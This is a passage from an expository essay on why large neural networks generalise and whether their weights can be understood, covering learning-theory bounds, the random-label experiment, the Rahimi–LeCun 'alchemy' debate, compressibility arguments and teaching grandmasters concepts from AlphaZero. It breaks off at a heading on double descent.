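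Statistical learning theory assumes that training examples and new examples come independently from the same source. A classifier's true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The goal is to prove an upper limit on the gap between the true error and the error on the training set.

For one classifier that somebody picked in advance, the training set works like an opinion poll. With m examples, the chance that the training error is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. But training picks its classifier after seeing the data, and in a large enough crowd some classifier will do well by luck. If a thousand people each toss ten coins, more likely than not somebody will get ten heads. The simplest remedy is to multiply the chance of a misleading result by the number of classifiers, N. Setting the product equal to a small probability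 δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every classifier at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, a network with W weights can represent at most 2^(32W) different classifiers, so ln N is at most about 22.2 × W. We set δ to 5%.

| Model | Weights | Training examples | Largest possible gap, in percentage points |
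|---|---|---|---|
| A formula with ten coefficients | 10 | 50,000 | 5 |
| The digit recogniser described earlier | 13,002 | 60,000 | 155 |
| A small image network from 2016 | 1,649,402 | 50,000 | 1,913 |

Only the bound for the formula is useful, because the other two are above 100%, which no error rate can exceed. Reducing the last figure to 10 points would require about 1.8 billion labelled images.

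Theorists usually replace the crude count N with a measure of *capacity*, meaning how flexibly a class of models can fit data. The best known is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points to which the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. For a single neuron with two inputs it is 3, and the XOR problem is a labelling of four points that the neuron can't produce. The VC dimension doesn't explain why large networks work either. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that, for networks of ReLU neurons, it grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers.

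Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, also proved a lower bound on the number of examples that fully connected networks with one hidden layer need to generalise reliably. For a network with W weights, any learning algorithm given fewer than on the order of W/ε examples will, for some sources of data, fail at least a fixed fraction of the time to get its error below ε. For 1.2 million weights and an error of 10%, the bound is on the order of twelve million examples.

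The words "for some sources of data" matter because a guarantee of this kind has to cover the most difficult data possible, and photographs of dogs are less difficult than that. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a guarantee of good generalisation requires finite capacity, but a model may generalise well without one. They also warn against treating the number of weights as the capacity. For example, the family of curves sin(αx) has one adjustable number, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

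The theory gave no reason to expect large networks to succeed, though it did not predict that they would fail. Many people read it as advice to keep models small or to use *regularisation*, which means any technique that discourages complicated solutions during training.

### The ImageNet result

In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat judged the neural networks of the day largely inadequate for difficult problems in perception. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers had mostly written networks off by the end of the 1990s. *Neural Networks (and more!)*, a chapter in a signal-processing textbook, says that trained weights generally look like random numbers, that it is "quite baffling" why they work, and that this has put off many scientists and engineers.

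In 2012, a network later known as AlexNet entered the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had over 60 million weights and was trained on about 1.2 million images, or some 50 weights per image. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist, told Nautilus in *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* that anyone who claims to understand the network would need "some understanding of these 60 million numbers".

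Theorists responded by looking for some other sense in which these networks were simple. Perhaps simplicity depended on the size of the weights rather than their number. Or perhaps gradient descent reached only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the architecture could represent, so the network's *effective* capacity was modest. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes cautious optimism in early 2016 that faded before the end of the year.

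### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in a standard set of photographs with a random one and trained ordinary networks on the result. A picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". The labels no longer had any relation to the pictures, so one would expect training to stall or slow down badly.

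Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained two kinds of convolutional network, which look for the same small patterns all over an image. These were small versions of AlexNet and of Inception, a Google design. They also trained plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 neurons. Every network had between 24 and 35 weights per training image. With regularisation switched off, the errors in percent were:

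| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 89.5 |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 89.4 |

The networks trained on random labels memorised the training set almost perfectly, but their error on new images was 90%, the rate expected from blind guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues hadn't changed any settings to make memorising easier, and training took only a few times longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network also memorised random labels for 95.2% of nearly 1.3 million photographs.

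Zhang and colleagues next scrambled the pixels of each image in a different random order, or replaced the images with pure noise. The training error still went to zero, and the networks began to fit sooner than they had with random labels on real photographs. The researchers suggest that two patches of noise differ more than two photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to give them different labels. Pure noise contains no information about its label, so no network could beat chance on new examples.

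The researchers also trained networks on data with only some of the labels corrupted. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as more labels were corrupted. Evidently a network can learn whatever regularity is left in the data while memorising the exceptions.

A short construction shows why memorising is possible at all. Suppose three examples lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the answers somebody wants are 5, 0 and 7. This network gives them:

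y = 5·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x − 1) + 12·ReLU(x − 2)

Each neuron outputs 0 until x passes its threshold, so one can set the outgoing weights in order from left to right. The weight of 5 makes the first answer correct, the −10 corrects the second without changing the first, and the 12 corrects the third. Inputs with many values, such as images, need one extra step that gives each input a separate position on a line. Zhang and colleagues proved in this way that 2n + d weights can fit any n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 2,352 values, this is 102,352 weights, and their Inception network had sixteen times as many. The evidence that gradient descent can find such weights came from the experiment, since the construction shows only that they exist.

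### What regularisation contributed

In practice, engineers use regularisation, and perhaps that is what makes networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues tested three common kinds: *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops; *weight decay*, which penalises large weights; and *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training.

On CIFAR-10, random cropping cut Inception's test error from 14.3% to 10.7%, but adding weight decay as well raised it slightly, to 11.0%. The choice of architecture mattered far more, since the plain network with three hidden layers had more weights than Inception and over three times the error. On ImageNet the regularisers did more, raising the share of images for which the network's top guess was right from 59.8% with none of them to 77.8% with all three. Regularisation can't explain why the network scored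 59.8% without it, when guessing would get 0.1%.

Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorising either. With both dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of its random labels. The one exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation may help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

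### Which explanations survive

Inception's architecture, size and training procedure can't by themselves explain its 14.3% test error, because all three were the same when the labels were random and the error was 90.2%. Any bound on the gap between training and test error that depends only on these three things has to hold in both cases. It therefore can't be lower than about 90 percentage points, so even a correct bound of this kind is too loose to explain the 14.3% error.

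This result rules out both the VC dimension and *Rademacher complexity* as explanations. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best model in a class can match random labels. The experiment comes close to measuring this directly, and the networks scored almost the maximum. A small effective capacity cannot be the explanation either, because ordinary gradient descent found the memorising weights.

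*Uniform stability* also fails to explain why networks generalise. It measures how much the result of training could change, in the worst case, if one example were different, and it does not depend on the labels. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the random-label paper, had recently used it to explain generalisation, so the experiment counted against their own work.

The theorems are still true, and an explanation could still depend on the data or on the particular weights that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a remark by Mikhail Belkin that the experiment does not exclude bounds based on the *margin*, which is roughly how far the right answer outscores the others. The argument also does not rule out bounds based on the size of the weights, because true and random labels may lead to weights of different sizes, though Zhang and colleagues doubted that existing bounds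 of this kind explained their results.

They were more interested in the possibility that gradient descent favours some solutions over others. A model with two weights and no hidden layer can fit a single training example, with input (1, 2) and answer 5, using the weights (5, 0), (1, 2) or (−1, 3), among others. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent can only move the weights in proportion to the input, so it arrives at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, even though nothing in the training objective penalises large weights. The same holds for linear models with any number of weights, as long as the weights start at zero.

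But Zhang and colleagues found that small weights are not a reliable sign of good generalisation. When they preprocessed a set of handwritten digits before fitting a linear model of this kind, the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to about 390.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, turned the experiment into a general test. A proposed measure of generalisation explains nothing if it has the same value for true labels as for random ones. They welcomed the work that had followed, including tighter bounds and the discovery of "double descent", in which test error falls again as models grow past the size at which they can fit everything. They wrote that a full mathematical account "remains challenging".

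The experiment poses a problem for both sides of the dispute over magic numbers. A network trained on random labels stores arbitrary answers in its weights. If it labels a dog an airplane, the only reason is that the photograph was randomly given that label. So a successful training recipe does not guarantee that there is any rule to find in the weights. But the same recipe, used with true labels, produced a network that correctly classified most of 10,000 photographs it had never seen, which no list of memorised answers could do.

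### The alchemy lecture

In December 2017, Recht and Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, received a prize at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, for a paper they wrote ten years earlier. Rahimi gave the lecture, which they had prepared together, and told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists discovered useful things, but they could not explain why their methods worked.

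His examples were about training. A colleague's network had broken overnight, and its error had jumped from under 25% to almost 100%, because somebody had changed how the software rounded numbers. Other users had found that adding the same numbers in a different order could make gradient descent reach a very different solution. On one small two-layer network, gradient descent stalled without reaching a minimum.

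Rahimi also singled out *batch normalisation*, a popular technique that rescales the activations in a layer to give them a standard average and spread across each small batch of examples. Its inventors had said in 2015 that it worked by reducing shifts in the distribution of activations during training. As Steinhardt and a co-author complained in *ACM Queue*, the inventors never specified how to measure these shifts, yet others repeated the explanation as fact. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise after batch normalisation to bring the shifts back. The networks still trained about as well, so the accepted explanation was probably wrong.

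Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison to alchemy was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that useful artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple problems and turn to complicated ones only when they become important. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. In his view, the field had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because researchers demanded a guarantee that training would converge, and there was none. He compared people who use only methods they have a theory for to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light despite knowing they fell elsewhere.

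In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and solve immediate problems. He said that more theory for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that a newcomer could learn from, since the work "looks like magic" when people talk only about whole models and never about small parts.

Rahimi and Recht conceded more in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). The rounding failure had been an ordinary software bug. The new rounding had changed a setting in Adam, a variant of gradient descent, from its usual 0.999 to 1, which led to division by zero. Because of stage fright, Rahimi had also left out a sentence saying that batch normalisation works amazingly well. They stood by the rest, and wrote that "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort. When a colleague objected that the two-layer example was unrealistically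 extreme, they tried a much milder version and saw similar behaviour.

LeCun in turn conceded that the field needed to understand its methods better, and he was helping to organise a workshop for mathematicians on the subject. Apart from the word "alchemy", the two men disagreed mainly about how urgent the problem was.

### Technologies that came before their theory

People still use LeCun's historical argument, so it is worth checking. He listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and data communication, and the computer. He wrote that criticising his colleagues was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot.

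The steam engine fits well, because Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Watt improved them in the 1760s, long before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines in 1824. But Watt relied on measurement rather than trial and error. He measured how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine used, and found that each stroke took several times what the cylinder could hold, because the cold cylinder condensed most of it. That finding led him to invent the separate condenser. His measurement was the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi was asking for.

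The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before anyone had a satisfactory theory of how wings produce lift. Two years earlier, disappointed by their gliders, they had built a wind tunnel and compared some 200 small wing shapes.

Other items on LeCun's list are weaker, and his "almost always" is too strong. Radio did precede Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, as he said, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, decades before anyone sent a message with them. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, about ten years before engineers built a general-purpose electronic computer. Lasers and nuclear reactors, which LeCun doesn't mention, also began as theory.

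Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a single trainable neuron, in 1958. Zhang and colleagues note in their retrospective that theorists worked out in the 1960s why it generalises when some setting of its weights classifies every example correctly. They add that this theory doesn't carry over to networks with many nonlinear layers.

At most, the precedents show that it would be foolish to reject a method just because nobody can explain it yet. Even the lost decade of neural networks is a less clear example than LeCun suggests because, according to Communications of the ACM, the small networks of the time were also much worse than other methods at classifying images and sound. The precedents don't show that a theory always turns up. Every technology on LeCun's list eventually got one, but that may be why he thought of those examples. Surgeons have used ether since 1846, yet in 2018 scientists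 were still arguing about how general anaesthetics work.

They also show little about how far people can get without a theory. Boris Hanin, a mathematician who studies neural networks, used the steam engine to make nearly the opposite point. He told Quanta Magazine that engineers built good trains first but needed theory to get to rockets.

Cryptography, which is not on LeCun's list, may be the most instructive comparison. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the exchange, likens the field before Shannon and public-key methods to alchemy. For centuries people trusted ciphers because nobody they knew of had broken them, and many of those ciphers turned out to be easy to break. Past success is weak evidence that a system will withstand an opponent who can choose the next test. Image networks already faced this problem in 2017, when researchers at Kyushu University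 found that changing a single pixel could make a network mistake a taxi for a dog.

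## The argument that the weights have no short description, 2017 to 2026

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about how urgently the field needed explanations, but both assumed that explanations existed. Other researchers doubted this because they suspected that no account of a trained network could be much shorter than the list of its weights, which would leave little for a person to understand. Some of these doubts came from neuroscience, where many people had hoped that enough data would eventually reveal how the brain works.

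### A fully known microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that hope on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand. It ran the Apple I, and a near-identical chip ran Atari's game console. The Visual6502 team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation built from this map could run old video games while recording the state of every transistor, at about 1.5 gigabytes a second, which is more complete data than any neuroscientist has had about a human brain.

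Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal, and studied them with the standard methods of neuroscience. One method is to damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do, so they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were essential to two games and 186 to one, while disabling any of the rest made no difference.

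The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed in order to start up are not specific to that game. Each does a small part of some general job, such as adding two numbers. Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, just as some neurons respond to particular sights, but the ones that Jonas and Kording singled out had no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical summary of all the activity did pick out the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory, which are real parts of the chip, but knowing about them doesn't explain how it computes.

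Engineers can explain the chip much better. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the chip uses an adder, which is built from logic gates made of a few transistors each. Students learn this in an ordinary course, but Jonas and Kording could not have worked it out from their results.

Complete data is therefore not enough for an explanation. Engineers can record every weight and activation in a neural network and still be puzzled by it. But the chip did have an explanation, and Jonas and Kording blamed their methods for missing it. They thought they would have done better if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, or had known to look for adders. Someone who sees only noise in a network's weights may also be using the wrong methods. The comparison is only partly reassuring,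 because a small team designed the 6502 out of separate modules, while nobody designed the network's weights.

### Graves on irreducible numbers

In *Magic Numbers* (2018), an essay for Drawing Room, a London gallery, the AI researcher Alex Graves asked how a list of numbers can contain a view of the world. He argued that because a network only adds, multiplies and applies nonlinear functions, whatever is remarkable about it must be spread through its weights. He considered irreducibility their vital property, because a weight that someone could predict from the others would be unnecessary. He concluded that we should not expect a concise description of the contents of our brains. He also advised people who want to know how numbers can encode intelligence to stop asking where in the network the intelligence is.

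Graves was pessimistic about describing what training leaves behind, but not about understanding the training itself. He allowed that people might work out the principles by which a brain acquires its contents. He also thought that neural networks had already shown that very simple structures can produce very complex behaviour.

Actual networks are far from irreducible in Graves's sense. In 2013, Misha Denil and colleagues reported that in the best case they could predict more than 95% of a network's weights from the rest without losing any accuracy. Two years later, Song Han and colleagues compressed AlexNet from 240 megabytes to 6.9, also without losing accuracy. Anything irreducible must be in the compressed file, which is still larger than the text of the Bible.

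### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, turned a similar intuition into an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People need a compact description of a system in order to understand it in a meaningful way.
2. Some tasks have compact solutions, but others apparently don't.
3. The tasks that humans are good at depend on a vast number of facts about the world, and most of these facts do not follow from a few principles.
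4. A network that performs such tasks well has to contain those facts, so no compact description of it could perform as well.
5. The training recipe fits into a few pages of code.
6. So we understand networks much better through their recipes than through their weights.

They base the first premise on experience. People can teach a recipe, vary it and apply it to new problems because it is compact, whereas a finished set of weights is of little use beyond its training task. They concede that humans or other beings might someday learn to reason about systems that are not compact.

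Games illustrate the second premise. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. A Go game of 800 moves, with 100 plausible choices at each, would allow 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, possible games. Knowledge that eliminates half of them hardly helps. Go also seems to have a long tail of useful rules, so a player who masters any small number of them still has much to gain from the rest. People have tried for centuries to explain the game in instruction books, and Lillicrap and Kording consider the results largely a failure.

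To support the third premise, they use the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. Nobody could deduce from the material that the song exists. People recognise about 30,000 kinds of object and know many such facts about each. Meanwhile, attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet had run into difficulty below about 100,000 weights, and the compressed networks were no easier to interpret.

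The number of possible games is a poor guide to whether a short solution exists. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With large enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go. Yet Charles Bouton published a perfect strategy in 1901. The player writes the sizes of the heaps in binary, one above the other, and whenever possible leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Someone who had only watched an expert play might well have decided that no short rule could exist. Go probably has no short solution, but the fact that nobody knows one is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

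Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, or that somebody may prove it impossible. They describe success as having a language in which programmers could write a powerful network without training it. Researchers have since written a few small circuits by hand, but nothing close to a whole image recogniser.

### Wolfram's stone wall

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the complexity of networks to the complexity of the world. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram, who founded the company that makes Mathematica, instead attributes it to the search for weights. In place of neural networks he uses *rule arrays*, grids of black and white cells that are simple enough to draw. One of two rules sets each cell's colour, based on three cells in the row above. The choices of rule across the grid correspond to a network's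 weights. To train a grid, Wolfram changes one choice at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

One task was to start with a single black cell and produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The two rules, known by their numbers, were these:

- *Rule 4* makes a cell black only if the cell directly above was black and both of that cell's neighbours were white.
- *Rule 146* makes a cell black if all three cells above were black, or if the middle one was white and exactly one of its neighbours was black.

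This is easy to solve by hand. Under rule 4, a lone black cell stays black forever and nothing around it changes. Under rule 146, a lone black cell turns white. So the solution uses rule 4 everywhere except in the black cell's column at the step where the pattern should end. Rule 146 applies there and turns the cell white, leaving no black cells.

Random changes usually miss this solution. They tend to produce a tangled pattern that also lasts exactly 50 steps, and the pattern is different on each attempt. Wolfram got similar tangles when he trained grids to compute a simple mathematical function. He couldn't see a mechanism in them and concluded that they just "happen to work".

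Wolfram explains this with an idea he has promoted for decades. A process is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it does is to run every step. He thinks training finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to suit the task. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of shaping bricks to fit. The wall's pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were there. He therefore expects no general account of how trained systems do what they do. He grants that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" in which simple regularities hold, but he sees no guarantee that these will concern anything people care about.

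The 50-step example adds something to Lillicrap and Kording's case. The task is trivial and involves no facts about the world, so a messy mechanism need not reflect a complicated task. But showing that a mechanism is irreducible takes much more than showing that it is messy. Wolfram judges the grids largely by looking at pictures of them, and does not prove that any of them lacks a shortcut.

How messy the solution is also depends on the search method. On a similar task, Wolfram started from a uniform grid, always made the single change that helped most, and reached a solution he calls "mechanical". Gradient descent is more like that procedure than like random mutation. But the procedure usually got stuck when Wolfram tried it on the mathematical function, so the first result doesn't show that a better search always produces tidy solutions.

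### How long is the recipe?

"No short description" can have an exact meaning. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a list of numbers, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A training recipe is a program that prints weights, provided that one also supplies the data and the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its random choices. So:

K(weights) ≤ code + data + seed

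The code also has to specify the order in which the hardware adds numbers, since, as Rahimi noted in his lecture, a different order can lead to different weights. All of this should still fit in a few megabytes, and the seed takes only a few bytes. The data takes far more space. The table gives approximate sizes.

| Network | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, trained on CIFAR-10 | 6.6 MB | 154 MB |
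| AlexNet | 240 MB | 140 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta | 810 GB | 60 TB |
| AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind | 90 MB | none |

The full recipe completely describes the weights of the first three networks, but it isn't short, because the data is 23 to nearly 600 times as large as the weights. This agrees with Lillicrap and Kording's view that the data is the part nobody can compress or communicate.

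AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so its training data came from the rules and the program. A few megabytes of code and a seed could in principle reproduce all 90 megabytes of weights. These weights therefore have a short description in the exact sense, but it doesn't help anyone understand why AlphaZero plays one move rather than another.

Lillicrap and Kording use Go as their example of a game that resists compression, but its rules fit on a page. The complexity of a good Go network therefore can't come from an incompressible world and must come from the amount of computation. Even perfect play has a very short description (try every possible continuation to the end and pick the best), but no computer could ever finish the search.

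The length of a description matters less than whether anyone can use it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a theory of information for observers with limited computing power, and proves that a deterministic computation can create information for them. For example, a short seed fixes everything a cryptographic random number generator produces, yet nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the output from coin tosses.

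A better version of the magic numbers view would therefore be that a network's weights have no description that is both short and quick to use. The version without a time limit is also impossible to prove, although someone could refute it by finding a short program that produces the weights. Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent system of axioms has some length L such that no proof in the system can show that a particular list of numbers needs a program longer than L. Any impossibility proof of the kind Lillicrap and Kording mention will therefore have to take running time into account.

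### Descriptions that leave things out

Lillicrap and Kording want a description that could do the network's job. They note that approximate systems tend to perform worse the more one compresses them. That is a good reason not to replace a network with a summary of it, but people do not usually expect an explanation to replace the thing it explains. The engineers' account of the 6502 leaves out most of what individual transistors do, and nobody could build the chip from it, but Jonas and Kording still presented it as an example of satisfying understanding.

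He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that people who study neural networks use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. Their example is a cash register. At the top level, it adds. At the next level, it might add decimal numbers from the right and carry when a sum passes nine. At the lowest level, it does this with gears or silicon. The top-level description is one word long and accurate, but it doesn't mention any of the machine's parts.

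They suggest that a language model might write grammatical sentences by finding the subject, determining whether it is singular or plural, and choosing the verb to match. If so, this would be a short description of a real procedure, even though the model also needs to know thousands of nouns that it couldn't derive from any principle. Similarly, a person can understand how to look something up in an encyclopedia without having read it.

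Lillicrap and Kording show that no short description could contain everything a network has learned. I think the main gap in their argument is that they do not show the network lacks short procedures for using that knowledge, because they look for compact principles only in the training recipe. Someone could still defend their conclusion by arguing that training mixes facts and procedures so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. That may be true of some networks, but finding out requires examining their weights.

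Some neuroscientists hope for a lossy description of the brain, a theory like the physics of gases, which needs only a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas a brain cell may be unique and its memory may go back to the animal's birth.

Their answer applies to trained networks too. Swapping two identical molecules in a gas changes nothing measurable, but swapping the biases of the two hidden neurons in the first XOR network changes its output for (1,0) from 1 to −2. So a few averages will never reveal what a network has learned about balloons. Averages can still be useful, as temperature is to physicists even though it doesn't reveal where any particular molecule is. A network's average error might follow a simple law even if its individual weights don't, which is what researchers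 try to show with statistical theories of training. Wolfram accepts that large systems often have smooth training curves, but doubts that such regularities reveal much about how a network processes information.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

If the knowledge in a network's weights were indivisible, nobody could take out a piece and teach it to a person. AlphaZero is a good test of this because it plays chess better than any human and learned without seeing human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that, surprisingly, many of its internal representations correspond closely to concepts that human players use. The finding left open whether people could also learn anything new from AlphaZero.

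Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such things. AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation that it preferred with others that it had rejected. They recorded the activations of one layer after each move, z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for a rejected one, and looked for a list of numbers v such that

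v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

after every move. The dot means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Many lists would satisfy this, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. The result is a candidate for a concept, something that the preferred plan has more of than its rivals. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

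The researchers filtered the candidates for concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The selection for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find new concepts, the researchers kept only those they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

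They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
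|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king so much that, in one continuation, White could safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

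Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes one of the failures, which involved giving up material for space. It also reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes after the lesson but then chose a different one.

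This evidence is modest, because only four people took part and the puzzles before and after the lesson may have differed in difficulty. The standard error that Schut and colleagues give for the average improvement, 0.12 puzzles per concept, also looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls, for a net gain of eleven puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The average improvement of 0.85 would probably still be more than chance, but by a smaller margin.

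A more serious problem is that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely because grandmasters look for hidden ideas all the time. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle the question. The researchers made that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not with the grandmasters.

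Even so, the study is evidence against the strongest form of the magic numbers view, because it suggests that at least some of what AlphaZero has learned comes in pieces small enough for a person to learn from a few examples. It doesn't show how much is like this, because the researchers selected the concepts for being teachable. They also couldn't fully explain in words what the puzzles on the bishop concept had in common. The grandmasters gained something closer to an experienced user's practical understanding than to an explanation of how the weights produce a move.

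Scientists would probably want more than that. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, who points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and that scientists need to be able to explain their methods to one another. Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who applies AI to physics, told Huckins that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that no physicist can understand. He called this the "dystopia of future science", but he thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

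## Explanations of why very large networks generalise, 2017 to 2026

It may be possible to explain why training produces weights that work on new inputs even if nobody can describe what a large network has learned. The random-label experiment showed that the same training method could also memorise random labels, so theorists knew that the explanation had to involve the data or the particular weights that training finds. The explanations they have proposed since then overlap a good deal.

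### What gradient descent prefers

Many weight settings fit the training examples, but training may tend to reach some more often than others. Researchers call this tendency an *implicit bias* because the training objective doesn't include it.

The clearest case is the linear model, for which Zhang and colleagues had noted that gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. The proof is short. Suppose the model has more weights than training examples. Write w for its list of weights, xᵢ for the inputs of example i, and eᵢ for the current error on that example. With squared error and step size η, gradient descent changes the weights by

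Δw = −2η(e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ)

So every step adds multiples of the training inputs to w. If w starts at zero, it always remains a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Now suppose that training reaches an exact fit w, and that w + u is some other exact fit. Both give the same answers on the training set, so u·xᵢ = 0 for every example. Since w is built entirely from the xᵢ, u·w = 0 as well, and therefore

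|w + u|² = |w|² + 2u·w + |u|² = |w|² + |u|²

Of all the exact fits, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the *minimum-norm* solution. By the same argument, if the weights start somewhere other than zero, training finds the exact fit nearest to the starting point.

Simon and colleagues review work on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear function between them. These networks learn the strongest patterns connecting inputs to outputs first and the weaker ones later. Researchers have suggested that learning in this order helps networks generalise by separating signal from noise. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

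The preferred solution may not be a good one. In the earlier example, with inputs (1, 2) and answer 5, gradient descent found the weights (1, 2). Recording the second input in millimetres instead of centimetres changes the inputs to (1, 20) and the minimum-norm weights to about (0.012, 0.249). Both models fit the example exactly, but for a new case with inputs (3, 0), the first predicts 3 and the second predicts about 0.04. A preference for small weights helps only if the inputs or the architecture are arranged so that small weights suit the task.

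### Double descent

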